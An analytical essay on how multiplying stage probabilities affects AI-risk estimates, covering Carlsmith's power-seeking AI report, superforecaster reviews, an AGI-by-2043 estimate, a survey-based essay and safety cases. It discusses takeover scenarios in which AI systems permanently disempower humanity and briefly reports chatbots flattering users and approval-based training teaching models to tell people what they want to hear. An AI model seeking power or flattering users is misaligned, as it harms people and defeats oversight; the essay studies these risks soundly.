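Participants in the thread also argued about hindsight. One defended Yudkowsky's comment as a claim about systematically bad thinking, with the report as an example, and not just a complaint about a wrong guess. Another replied that a correct prediction made in advance deserves credit, but that calling the answer obvious afterwards adds nothing. A critic also objected that the description of the report was misleading and that the report wasn't representative of moderates anyway. The objection about hindsight seems right, especially since the original charge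 was wrong about the premise.

### Granting the first two premises

The critics want forecasters to condition properly on the earlier stages, and readers can do this with Carlsmith's own numbers. If premises 1 and 2 are true, the probabilities of the remaining four multiply to 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9%. His estimate for someone who knows that APS systems are coming and that incentives to build them are strong was therefore already about 10%.

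By 2026 there was good evidence for premises 1 and 2. METR had measured an AI agent that completed about half of the software tasks that take people nearly five hours, and such tasks require making and carrying out plans. That doesn't show that the agent outperforms the best humans at work that brings power, or that it understands what it could gain from power. But premise 1 allows until 2070, and 65% now looks too low. On premise 2, companies are already building and selling agents that plan and act. Some other design may be more useful by the time APS systems are feasible, but companies clearly have an incentive to build systems that can do such work. Raising both estimates to 95% brings the product of the six probabilities to 8.9%.

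Carlsmith gave the first two premises a 52% chance of both being true, so learning that they were true would not discredit his original estimate. But it would make the 5% figure out of date, and anyone who still quotes it as the risk should say that nearly half of Carlsmith's doubt was about whether such systems would be built.

Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 took into account that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on safety. Soares also said he would be much more hopeful if powerful AI arrived after 2070. If APS systems arrive in the next few years, researchers will have had much less time than Carlsmith assumed, so the probability of premise 3 should probably be higher. Raising it to 60% would make the total 15% with the first two premises granted. But working with real systems could also show that the problem is easier than Carlsmith feared, which would lower the probability again.

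If the first two premises are granted, Soares's probabilities give an 81% chance of catastrophe and Carlsmith's give 10%. Nearly all of the difference comes from premises 3, 4 and 5, to which Soares gave 90%, 95% and 95%, and Carlsmith gave 40%, 65% and 40%. Better conditioning might justify raising Carlsmith's probability for premise 5 and perhaps premise 4, as he partly conceded. Even if both were certain, his total would be only 38%, with premise 3 still at 40%. To go higher, he would have to become more confident in premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people will want to use.

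## What reviewers and superforecasters answered on the same premises

Soares was one of twelve people who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. He gave the highest overall risk, more than 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%. Thorstad saw a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. If they were, and a trillion dollars of damage had already occurred, he saw a 0.5% chance that humanity would permanently lose power.

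### The superforecasters' numbers

Carlsmith's employer also paid for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for this with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Carlsmith published the results in October 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, independently reviewed the report in September 2022 and answered almost the same survey as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined. After a final round in May 2023, the company took the median of everyone's latest forecast on each question.

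| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
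| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Stated probability of all six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, far below his 25%. So they mostly disagreed with him about what happens once dangerous systems are in use.

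A pull toward 50% doesn't explain their low total. Three of the six final medians are below 50%, and the kind of noise Costello and Watts describe would have made those figures too high. A group reluctant to give extreme probabilities would be unlikely to settle on 5% for premise 5.

### Why the medians don't multiply to the stated total

The final medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the median forecast for all six premises together is 1%. A gap can appear even if every forecaster multiplies perfectly, so a critic who takes this fivefold difference as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy could be wrong.

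The median for one stage can come from a different person than the median for another, so the product of the medians need not be anybody's forecast. Suppose three people judge two stages. Ann answers 90% and 30%, and Bob answers 30% and 90%, so each person's answers multiply to 27%. If Carol answers 30% to both, the median for each stage is 30%, and the medians multiply to 9%. If she answers 90% to both, the medians multiply to 81%. In both cases, the median of the three people's own products is 27%.

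In September 2022 the gap was in the opposite direction, as the product of the medians was 0.9%, three times the median stated total. By May 2023 the product had fallen by about three quarters, while the stated total had risen to 1%. If the gap measured bias, multiplying would have given too high an answer in the first round and too low an answer in the last.

Twenty of the original 21 gave a number for every premise. The median of their individual products is 0.14%, but the mean is 1.5%, because three people's answers multiply to about 16%, 8% and 3%. The choice between median and mean therefore matters as much here as the choice between multiplying and estimating directly. Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason as with the two models of the control rods.

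### Whether multiplying changed anyone's answer

Good Judgment also mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy in its survey and asked whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a significantly higher or lower answer than estimating the probability of catastrophe directly. Carlsmith's post doesn't include a tally of the replies, which are spread across the individual reviews. Four of the 21 superforecasters declined to publish their reviews.

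The numbers from September 2022 provide some indirect evidence. Seventeen people gave all six probabilities and a single figure for the total, not counting one who answered under two definitions and whose answers Carlsmith averaged. For 13 of the 17, the stated total is the product of the six answers, or close to it. That doesn't show that their direct estimates agreed with their products, because they could have calculated the total by multiplying.

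Only four gave a clearly different total, and three of those went higher:

| Product of the forecaster's six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|
| 0.007% | 5% |
| 0.4% | 15% |
| 2.8% | 5% |
| 16% | 12% |

In the first two rows, the stated total equals the forecaster's answer to premise 5. These two forecasters may have read premise 5 as asking for the overall chance that humanity loses power, without assuming the earlier premises. If so, multiplying their answers counts the same doubts several times, which would explain why the products are about 700 and 37 times lower than the stated totals. This would be a cruder failure to condition than the one Yudkowsky suspected. But this is only a guess from the numbers, and two people out of 17 can't explain a low median.

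Most of the earlier reviewers multiplied too. Nine of them gave all six probabilities, and eight of those gave a total that matches the product. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, who put the total at 65% although his answers multiply to 44%. He and Soares were the only reviewers to raise the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have deliberately corrected for it.

### A separate question about AGI

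The superforecasters also answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause a catastrophe by 2200. That is six times their total for Carlsmith's premises, which makes it tempting to treat the 6% as the direct estimate that multiplying had hidden. But the two questions have little in common:

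| | Carlsmith's premises | Separate question |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Nothing | AGI exists by 2070 |
| Deadline for the catastrophe | 2070 | 2200 |
| Technology | APS systems | AGI |
| Route | All six premises | Any loss of control of AGI |
| Outcome | Lasting loss of power that is also an existential catastrophe | Extinction or drastically reduced potential |

Multiplying a 40% chance of AGI by a 6% chance of catastrophe given AGI removes the first difference and gives 2.4%. The deadline is harder to adjust for because the result depends on how the risk is spread over time. If AGI arrives in 2050 and the yearly risk is constant afterwards, a 6% risk over the next 150 years is about 0.8% over the first 20. Multiplying that by 40% gives roughly 0.3% by 2070, which is between the product of the medians and the stated 1%. If most of the danger comes in the first few years after AGI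 arrives, nearly all of the 2.4% could fall before 2070. The superforecasters' 6% is compatible with both cases, so we can't tell from it whether their answers on the six premises were too low.

The definition of the technology also makes a large difference. The same group gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 and a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith notes that the two figures are compatible because the thresholds differ, but leaves open whether they differ enough to explain the gap. In a separate project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under yet another definition, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

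Sceptics can also give high probabilities when a question covers a longer period and a broader set of outcomes. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, describes a study of 11 people, nine of them superforecasters, who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The group still put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, where severe harm included falling populations and very low well-being as well as extinction.

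The format of the answer can matter even more. In a survey discussed in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the public's estimates of extinction risk differed by six orders of magnitude depending on whether people answered in percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised them. The result may not carry over to superforecasters, but it is a reason not to assume a direct estimate is correct when using it to check a product of stage probabilities.

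### Answers that rise and fall together

In 2023 a forum writer checked the earlier reviewers' answers for bias and found that those who gave one premise a high probability tended to give high probabilities to others. He concluded that people underestimate how strongly the premises are connected. He thought this error mattered much more than leaving out other routes to catastrophe, because a catastrophe of this kind would usually involve all or nearly all of Carlsmith's premises.

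He suggested general beliefs that might link them. Someone who expects sudden jumps in many fields will expect AI safety to be hard and a contained disaster to become uncontainable quickly. Someone who thinks society is bad at resisting strong incentives will expect companies to build dangerous systems and then use them carelessly.

But correlation between people's answers is different from correlation between events. Suppose an optimist gives every premise 30% and a pessimist gives every premise 90%. Across these two people, the answers to any one premise correlate perfectly with the answers to any other, even if both people have conditioned each premise correctly on the earlier ones. The reviewers were already giving conditional probabilities, so we can't conclude from a correlation between their answers that they conditioned too little.

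The order of averaging and multiplying matters to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to trust. If the optimist and the pessimist are equally credible, their average answer for each of the six premises is 60%, and these averages multiply to 4.7%. But the optimist's own total is 0.07% and the pessimist's is 53%, which average to 27%. The gap is smaller for the nine reviewers who gave all six probabilities. Their average answers multiply to 5.6%, about half the 11% average of their nine products.

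The forum writer put almost no trust in his own statistic. He had only about a dozen reviewers, the correlations for different pairs of premises weren't independent, and he had to split Soares's combined probabilities between premises, which by itself makes some answers correlate. The superforecasters' first-round answers allow a small check of the two pairs he explained. Among the 20 who answered every premise, the correlation between premises 3 and 5 is 0.17. Between premises 2 and 4 it is −0.35, the opposite of what he expected. With so few people, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

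His argument about conditioning doesn't depend on the statistic. People usually estimate these probabilities because someone else has given a higher one. As Soares had argued, that person deserves more credit if the early premises come true, even if you can't tell what they understood. The forum writer compared this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. By the fourth day she should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even though her reasons for each trade were unrelated.

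Carlsmith's and Soares's numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident in Carlsmith's probabilities and 20% confident in those from Soares's longer list. Carlsmith gave the first four premises a 14% chance of all being true, and Soares gave them 73%. If all four are true, the reader's confidence in Soares's probabilities should rise to 57%, and she should give premise 5 a probability of about 72%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

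The forum writer also appealed to a theorem about logical inductors. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical statements, so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it at limited risk. Suppose a simple program prints an endless series of statements that are consistent with the reasoner's axioms. Even if the reasoner doesn't know how the program works, the probability it gives the next statement, assuming all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100% as the series goes on.

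Ordinary probability has a similar result. Anyone who gives an endless list of claims some chance of all being true must eventually give each new claim a probability of nearly 100%, given that the earlier ones are true, because infinitely many factors of 99% or less multiply to zero. But neither result shows how soon the factors must rise, and that could happen after the sixth premise. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the argument but doesn't settle what Carlsmith should have answered for premise 5.

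One reader argued more bluntly against long lists, claiming that someone who splits an outcome into six stages has only an 8% chance of avoiding an underestimate of its probability. He got the 8% by multiplying six guesses, which started at 90% and fell to 50%.

### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the superforecasters' numbers. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. On premise 6, whether losing power would be an existential catastrophe, he saw less reason to defer because the question is largely ethical. That premise accounts for only a modest part of the gap between his estimate and theirs. Replacing the superforecasters'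 40% with his 95% raises the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

His first reason is weaker than it looks, as he partly acknowledges. Good forecasters may be better mainly at judging how much weight each consideration deserves, and a written review may not show that skill.

Carlsmith also accepted that he had to move at least a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, lower ones must reduce it. The size of the reduction depends on what he expected them to say. Suppose his estimate was 10%, he thought it 80% likely that they would give lower numbers than his, and he would have raised his estimate to 14% if they hadn't. His estimate should then fall to 9%, since 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% is 10%. He hadn't written down a forecast of their answers, but he thought he would have expected lower ones.

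Carlsmith also cited the XPT as evidence that superforecasters give lower numbers even after engaging in some depth with the arguments. One participant disputed this in a comment on his post, saying that most superforecasters in the tournament hadn't engaged in any depth and that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup. The complaint doesn't apply directly to the Good Judgment project, where the superforecasters wrote reviews of the report.

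The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the XPT forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by then. It reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than forecasters expected on tests such as MATH and MMLU. This is a reason to defer less to superforecasters about when powerful AI will arrive. But the superforecasters in the Good Judgment project were already more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be possible by 2070. They differed from him most on whether people could stop a disaster from becoming permanent, and test scores are little evidence about that.

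## Three other stage-wise estimates of AI outcomes

### Ten stages to cheap AGI

Critics have made the same charge against estimates that use quite different stages from Carlsmith's. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all human work at no more than human cost, with the limit set at $25 an hour. They did not estimate the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe.

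They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, and gave each of ten stages a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed:

| Stage, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms for such an AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running one costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Cheap, capable robots are widely available | 60% | 2.3% |
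| 5. Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Stage 3 lowers the product most. Its estimate rests on a comparison with the human brain, which assumes that a computer needs roughly a million operations to match one firing of a synapse, a connection between two nerve cells. The main worry for stage 2 is that some learning requires real experience. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, can't rely on simulation alone and have to send fleets onto real roads. If AGI arrived in 2038, there might be too little time left to train it for every job.

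Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and admitted that ten probabilities will almost always multiply to a low number. Ten factors of 80% give 11%, and ten of 70% give 3%. They denied that they had conditioned their estimates badly. For their 46% for chips and power, they assumed a world already on its way to AGI, and the figure would be far lower without that assumption. They thought the same world would face more regulation and a higher risk of war, so conditioning lowered some factors and raised others.

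### Conditioning on the wrong question

A commenter named Paul objected that the list needlessly required every item to hold. Suppose five independent things affect how fast AI improves, and each is equally likely to turn out above or below average. Their total will be above average half the time, but requiring all five to be above average gives a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. Progress towards AGI may depend on the total, because very efficient algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and a very capable AI can manage with worse robots.

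The authors answered that they were multiplying conditional probabilities. Paul replied that this doesn't help, and his example supports him. If the five things are independent, the second still has a 50% chance of being above average when the first is, so the correct conditional probabilities also multiply to 1 in 32. This is the probability that all five are above average, but the question was about their total.

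Paul took back part of his criticism when he saw that stage 3 already allows for a wide range of computing needs, including algorithms much more efficient than the brain. He was then unsure what stages 1 and 2 added. He also thought stage 3 alone seemed to imply the conclusion, since a system that does a person's work for $25 an hour is more or less what the estimate was meant to predict.

Another commenter questioned the 62% chance that something in stages 6 to 10 derails AGI. The commenter argued that if the first five stages have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, any success would probably come just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or a pandemic to interfere. Sanders replied that derailments happen before AGI arrives, in a world that would otherwise have reached it in time. The authors added elsewhere that such a world has few years to spare, so a delay could easily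 push AGI past 2043.

That is a good answer, but it means the two halves of the list can't vary separately. If the first five stages were easier, AGI would tend to come earlier and a delay would matter less. If their product rose from 1.1% to 10%, and the extra time raised the chance of avoiding derailment from 38% to 60%, the total would be 6%, fifteen times the original.

Sanders accepted one criticism about conditioning. The 70% chance that war would not derail progress depends heavily on the risk of China invading Taiwan, because chip production currently depends on Taiwan. A world that had massively expanded production would probably depend on Taiwan less, and he agreed that the estimate might be too anchored to today's factories. However, raising 70% to 85% only moves the total from 0.40% to 0.49%.

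### Five derailments and no shortcuts

The most damaging objection was that the list has five events that could delay AGI and none that could speed it up. In the comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the critic of the derailment stages suggested three: an international race to build AGI, breakthroughs made by an AGI too expensive for ordinary work, and an economic boom that brings heavy investment in the technology. If each has a 5% chance of producing AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise have missed that date, the chance that at least one does is 14%, which raises the total from 0.4% to over 14%.

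The critic acknowledged that 5% might be too high, because if most worlds would miss the deadline by decades, only an enormous push would close the gap. But even 1% for each route raises the total to about 3%, eight times the published figure. The authors replied that adding these routes was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

One commenter also asked whether a war over Taiwan might bring AGI forward, and put the chance of that at about 20%. The authors had estimated only the chance that wars would delay it. When the stages account for how an event could make an outcome less likely but not how it could make it more likely, their product will tend to be too low.

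Kaufman defended the method in the same comments and asked for more cases where people had used it and the outcome was known. The outcome of the 2043 estimate won't be known for a long time unless such an AGI arrives early.

### Which early stages events can test

By late 2026, about three and a half of the twenty years to the 2043 deadline had passed. A stage can succeed before the deadline but can't definitely fail until then, so for now most evidence can only shift the probabilities.

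Stage 5 is the easiest to track, because anyone can compare the yearly output of chips and electricity with the growth an AGI economy would need. Stage 3 is partly testable, since METR's results show that AI agents can do some software tasks that take people hours, and a buyer can compare the cost of running an agent with a programmer's wages. But stage 3 is about the cost of nearly any human work, so cheap AI programming isn't enough to show that it has been met. Stages 2 and 4 depend largely on how much real-world practice a machine needs to learn a new physical job and how much its body costs.

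Stage 1 is hard to score even with hindsight, because algorithms and computing power can substitute for each other. In the discussion of the estimate, one person imagined a computer that could use 10⁵⁰ operations for training, far more than is possible. He gave the algorithms of 2023 an 80% chance of producing AGI on it, and those of 2013 a 50% chance. His questioner put the chance of success on the first try at zero, rounded to a tenth of a percent. The two could watch the same progress in AI and still disagree about whether stage 1 had succeeded.

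Setting the probability of both software stages to 100% raises the total only from 0.4% to 1.7%, so impressive AI models aren't strong evidence against the estimate unless they also change the probabilities of the later stages. If the risk of derailment is spread evenly over the twenty years, and nothing so far has caused a lasting delay, the chance of avoiding it rises only from 38% to 45%. That change by itself raises the total from 0.4% to 0.47%.

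### Typical risk and expected risk

In 2022 a health economist posted the essay "Dissolving AI Risk" on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay replaces the single probability for each of Carlsmith's premises with a spread of probabilities. The economist surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but without the 2070 deadline and on the assumption that people would invent AGI.

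A computer then picked one answer to each question, possibly from different people, and multiplied the answers together. It did this 5,000 times. The economist treated each product as the risk in one world we might be living in, and found that about half of these worlds had a risk below 3%. The economist concluded that the best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%.

The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 products is 9.65%. The 1.6% comes from a geometric mean, which multiplies numbers together and takes a root instead of adding them and dividing. (The economist applied it to odds, which makes little difference when probabilities are small.)

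Suppose a careless electrician wired half of the 1,000 houses in a town, and each of those has a 20% chance of catching fire this year. A careful electrician wired the rest, and each of those has a 0.2% chance. The town should expect 101 fires, 100 in the first group and one in the second, which matches the arithmetic mean risk of 10.1%. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.2 × 0.002, or 2%. An insurer who can't tell the houses apart and bases premiums on a 2% risk will expect only 20 fires.

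A homeowner who doesn't know who wired her house needs the mean too, even though she owns only one house and no house has a 10.1% risk. Given what she knows, the chance that her house will burn is 10.1%. Someone deciding how much to spend now on preventing an AI catastrophe also needs the mean. The geometric mean describes something closer to a typical case, and it can be low even if most of the danger comes from a large minority of cases.

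The economist argued that high and low answers don't cancel when people multiply them, because even a 100% answer can't raise a product that a 10% answer has lowered. This is true of a typical product, but not of the mean of all the products. Suppose everyone gives a stage 40%, and then half change their answer to 79% and the other half to 1%. The stage's average is still 40%, so if the answers are independent, the mean of the products doesn't change. But the stage's geometric mean falls from 40% to 9%. More uncertainty about a stage therefore lowers the essay's headline figure without making a catastrophe any less likely.

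One commenter showed this with a bet on two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with both equally likely, and you win if both coins land heads. Your chance is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth taking because it gains $5 on average, but someone who trusted the 9% figure would refuse it.

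Other commenters pointed out that a geometric mean of odds often works well for combining several people's forecasts. That may justify using it on different people's answers to one question, but it is a poor reason to use it on the resulting risks if they represent different worlds we might be in, as they do in the essay.

The essay makes a better case for finding out which kind of world we are in. If a $100 inspection reveals who wired a house, the owner can replace dangerous wiring and leave safe wiring alone. The economist thought the most informative question about AI was whether people could contain a system trying to take power, and wanted funders to spend more on answering it. But a spread of survey answers may only reflect disagreement among respondents, and AI research can play the role of the inspection only if the question has an answer that researchers can find.

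### Mixing answers from different people

The simulation draws each answer separately, so it can combine an optimist's view of one stage with a pessimist's view of the next. If people's answers tend to be high together or low together, that discards much of the pattern. When a commenter asked about this, the economist multiplied each person's own answers instead:

| How answers are combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
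|---|---|---|
| Drawn separately for each question | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the mean. This matters to a reader who doesn't know whom to trust, though, as with the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, it doesn't prove that the events themselves are linked. The economist accepted that correlated answers were a serious weakness of the method.

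The headline figure also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When another commenter asked about outliers, the economist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to around 7%. The economist had already changed every answer of 0% to 1%. Otherwise, a single 0% would have made the geometric mean zero.

### Five ways out

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and listed five ways in which humanity might escape. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms's reply, quotes the list:

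| Way out, if the earlier ones fail | Chance | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People notice a near miss and shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog thought a 2.6% chance made such a catastrophe a more likely cause of death than a car accident, and he urged readers to consider working on the problem.

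He defended his conditioning by writing that even if AI systems turn out misaligned and no warning comes, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies. He contrasted this with Silver's stages, where a candidate who had passed the first three would very likely pass the rest.

Harms agreed that Bentham's Bulldog was not making the most obvious mistakes, but thought all three parts of Yudkowsky's charge still applied. On conditioning, he objected to the claim that an outside view of each step leaves considerable uncertainty. An outside view judges a case by how similar cases usually go, without examining its details. Harms argued that a forecaster who imagines a specific world where several safeguards have already failed can't judge the next step as though she knew nothing about that world.

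The second and third ways out show the problem best, because both are attempts to make AI safe. Suppose making AI safe is easy with 75% probability and hard with 25%. Ordinary training works 90% of the time if it is easy and 10% if it is hard, which gives the 70% in the table. If ordinary training fails, the probability that the task is hard rises from 25% to 75%. Suppose better methods then work 90% of the time if the task is easy and 30% if it is hard. Their overall chance of working is 75% before anyone knows that ordinary training failed, but only 45% afterwards. Using 45% instead of 70% gives a total risk of 4.8%.

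Bentham's Bulldog may already have allowed for the failure when he estimated 70%. But he gives ordinary training the same figure, which is surprising if both depend on how hard the problem is.

### Routes the list omits, and the yearly parody

Harms also named several routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. A person could use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon. People could gradually lose control to AI systems that outcompete them, without any sudden attack. Even if nearly all AI systems were safe, a single hostile one might be able to hold humanity hostage with a weapon nobody could defend against.

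Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% and, in a separate discussion, the risk from misuse at 8%. Combining the two gives a total of about 10%. He set out to estimate only the risk from misalignment, so leaving misuse off the list isn't a mistake in itself. But a reader who quoted 2.6% as his estimate of the danger from AI would understate it by a factor of about four.

Harms aimed his parody at the outside view. A person who knows nothing special about 2093 might feel that a 99% chance of survival is reasonable for that year and for every other year. Multiplying those probabilities over a hundred years gives a 63% chance of extinction.

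The result depends on differences in yearly survival probability that few people can judge intuitively. If the chance of survival is 99.9% per year, the chance of extinction over the century is 9.5%, but at 99.99% it is 1%. A forecaster would also need to consider what kind of world would have survived superintelligent AI until 2092, since its survival would be evidence that the yearly risk was low.

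The parody is a weaker objection to a list of five stages, because small errors have fewer chances to compound. If every factor in Bentham's Bulldog's product should be 1.1 times as large, the correct total is 4.2% instead of 2.6%. The errors would have to be much larger to bring him close to Harms's level of concern.

They do disagree that much about some of the factors. Bentham's Bulldog thought that ordinary training probably works because current models already seem friendly. Harms pointed to chatbots that had behaved badly or flattered their users, and argued that training on human approval teaches a system to tell people what they want to hear. He thought today's models only look safe because they are too weak to do much harm. Bentham's Bulldog conceded in conversation that the models' behavior had reflected an inability to act on their own more than niceness. Harms later acknowledged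 that Bentham's Bulldog meant ordinary training methods in general, not the one technique Harms had assumed.

Harms also disliked counting the chance that nobody builds superintelligence as a reason for a low estimate, because Bentham's Bulldog included a global ban in that 10%. If people ban superintelligence because they think it is dangerous, a successful ban is a poor argument that the warning was exaggerated. Removing that 10% chance raises the estimated risk only from 2.6% to 2.9%.

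### Changing one stage in each

The three estimates respond differently to a change in a single stage:

| Estimate | Stage changed | New result |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | Cost under $25 an hour, from 16% to 36% | 0.4% becomes 0.9% |
| "Dissolving AI Risk" | Average answer on failing to contain AI, from 50% to 75% | Mean of 9.7% becomes 14.5% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Better methods succeed, from 70% to 30% | 2.6% becomes 6.0% |

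According to the 2043 estimate, lowering the assumed computing requirement by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to stage 3. The first row uses the 20-point increase. The second row reflects a difference found in the survey, where people who didn't consider themselves experts put the chance of containing a dangerous AI at roughly 50%, and the experts put it at about 25%.

When an estimate lists ways to avoid disaster, it can be easy to misjudge how much a change in one probability affects the total risk. Raising the chance that better methods work from 70% to 80% cuts the total risk by a third, because their chance of failing falls from 30% to 20%. Raising the chance that AI can't defeat humanity from 20% to 30% cuts the total risk by only an eighth, because the chance that it can falls from 80% to 70%.

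The pull toward the middle explains little about why these numbers are low. If a tenth of remembered cases are misread, as in the earlier check of Carlsmith's figures, correcting the 2043 stage estimates lowers their product from 0.4% to 0.3%, and correcting the estimates by Bentham's Bulldog lowers their product from 2.6% to 2.1%. The products fall because the low estimates that do most to reduce them would have been even lower without the noise. For the 42 survey answers, the formula can't separate noise from real disagreement.

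Omitted routes are the largest source of error in the 2043 estimate, where including three speed-ups at 1% each would multiply the answer by eight. Correcting the war stage for poor conditioning adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Bentham's Bulldog's total for misalignment is more vulnerable to poor conditioning, since two of his five ways out depend on how hard it is to make AI safe. "Dissolving AI Risk" has the same problem because it draws each answer independently. It also considers only one AGI, as the economist acknowledged, so it leaves out the possibility of people containing the first dangerous system and failing with a later one. But its drop from 9.65% to 1.6% came from the choice of average, which Yudkowsky's criticism does not cover.

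## How safety cases add up doubt

Carlsmith and his critics estimated the chance of a disaster. A company that wants to deploy a dangerous system has to argue that the risk is acceptably low, and its argument may have far more steps than Carlsmith's six premises. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

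Britain adopted safety cases after a committee found in the 1970s that detailed regulations had not made workplaces safe. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) write in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that the regulations encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. A company running an oil platform or a railway now has to identify the hazards itself and explain why its precautions are good enough.

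### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case has a top claim, which rests on more specific sub-claims. Evidence such as test results supports the lowest sub-claims, and assumptions state the conditions under which each inference holds. A very small case for an AI model might look like this:

- **Top claim:** releasing the model won't help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks.
- **First sub-claim:** the model lacks the ability to help. The evidence is that it failed a set of hacking tasks, and the assumption is that these tests would have revealed the ability.
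- **Second sub-claim:** people will use the model only under the tested conditions, so nobody will give it extra training or better tools.

Suppose the developers thought before testing that the model was 70% likely to lack the ability, and that the tests detect the ability in 90% of models that have it. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 lack the ability and fail the tasks. The other 300 have it, and the tests miss 30 of them. So 700 of the 730 models that fail, or 96%, lack the ability. If there is a 95% chance that people will stay within the tested conditions, the probability that both sub-claims hold is 91%.

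A reviewer might instead treat the assumption about the tests as a third sub-claim and multiply 96%, 90% and 95%, which gives 82%. That counts the doubt about the tests twice, because the 96% already accounts for the chance that they miss the ability.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that high confidence in a claim can also come mostly from what people believed before they saw the evidence. If the developers had started at 95%, the same tests would have raised their confidence to 99.5%, an increase of only 4.5 points.

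### Ways of combining confidence

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases. Their paper *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gave two simple rules for calculating confidence in the top claim: multiply the confidence in all the claims that rest directly on evidence, or add up the doubts.

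If ten sub-claims are each 99% likely to be true, the doubts add up to 10%, so the probability that all ten hold is at least 90%, however they are related. If they are independent, the probability is 90.4%. Adding the doubts and multiplying the probabilities give similar results here, but at 90% each, adding gives a lower bound of zero and multiplying gives 35%.

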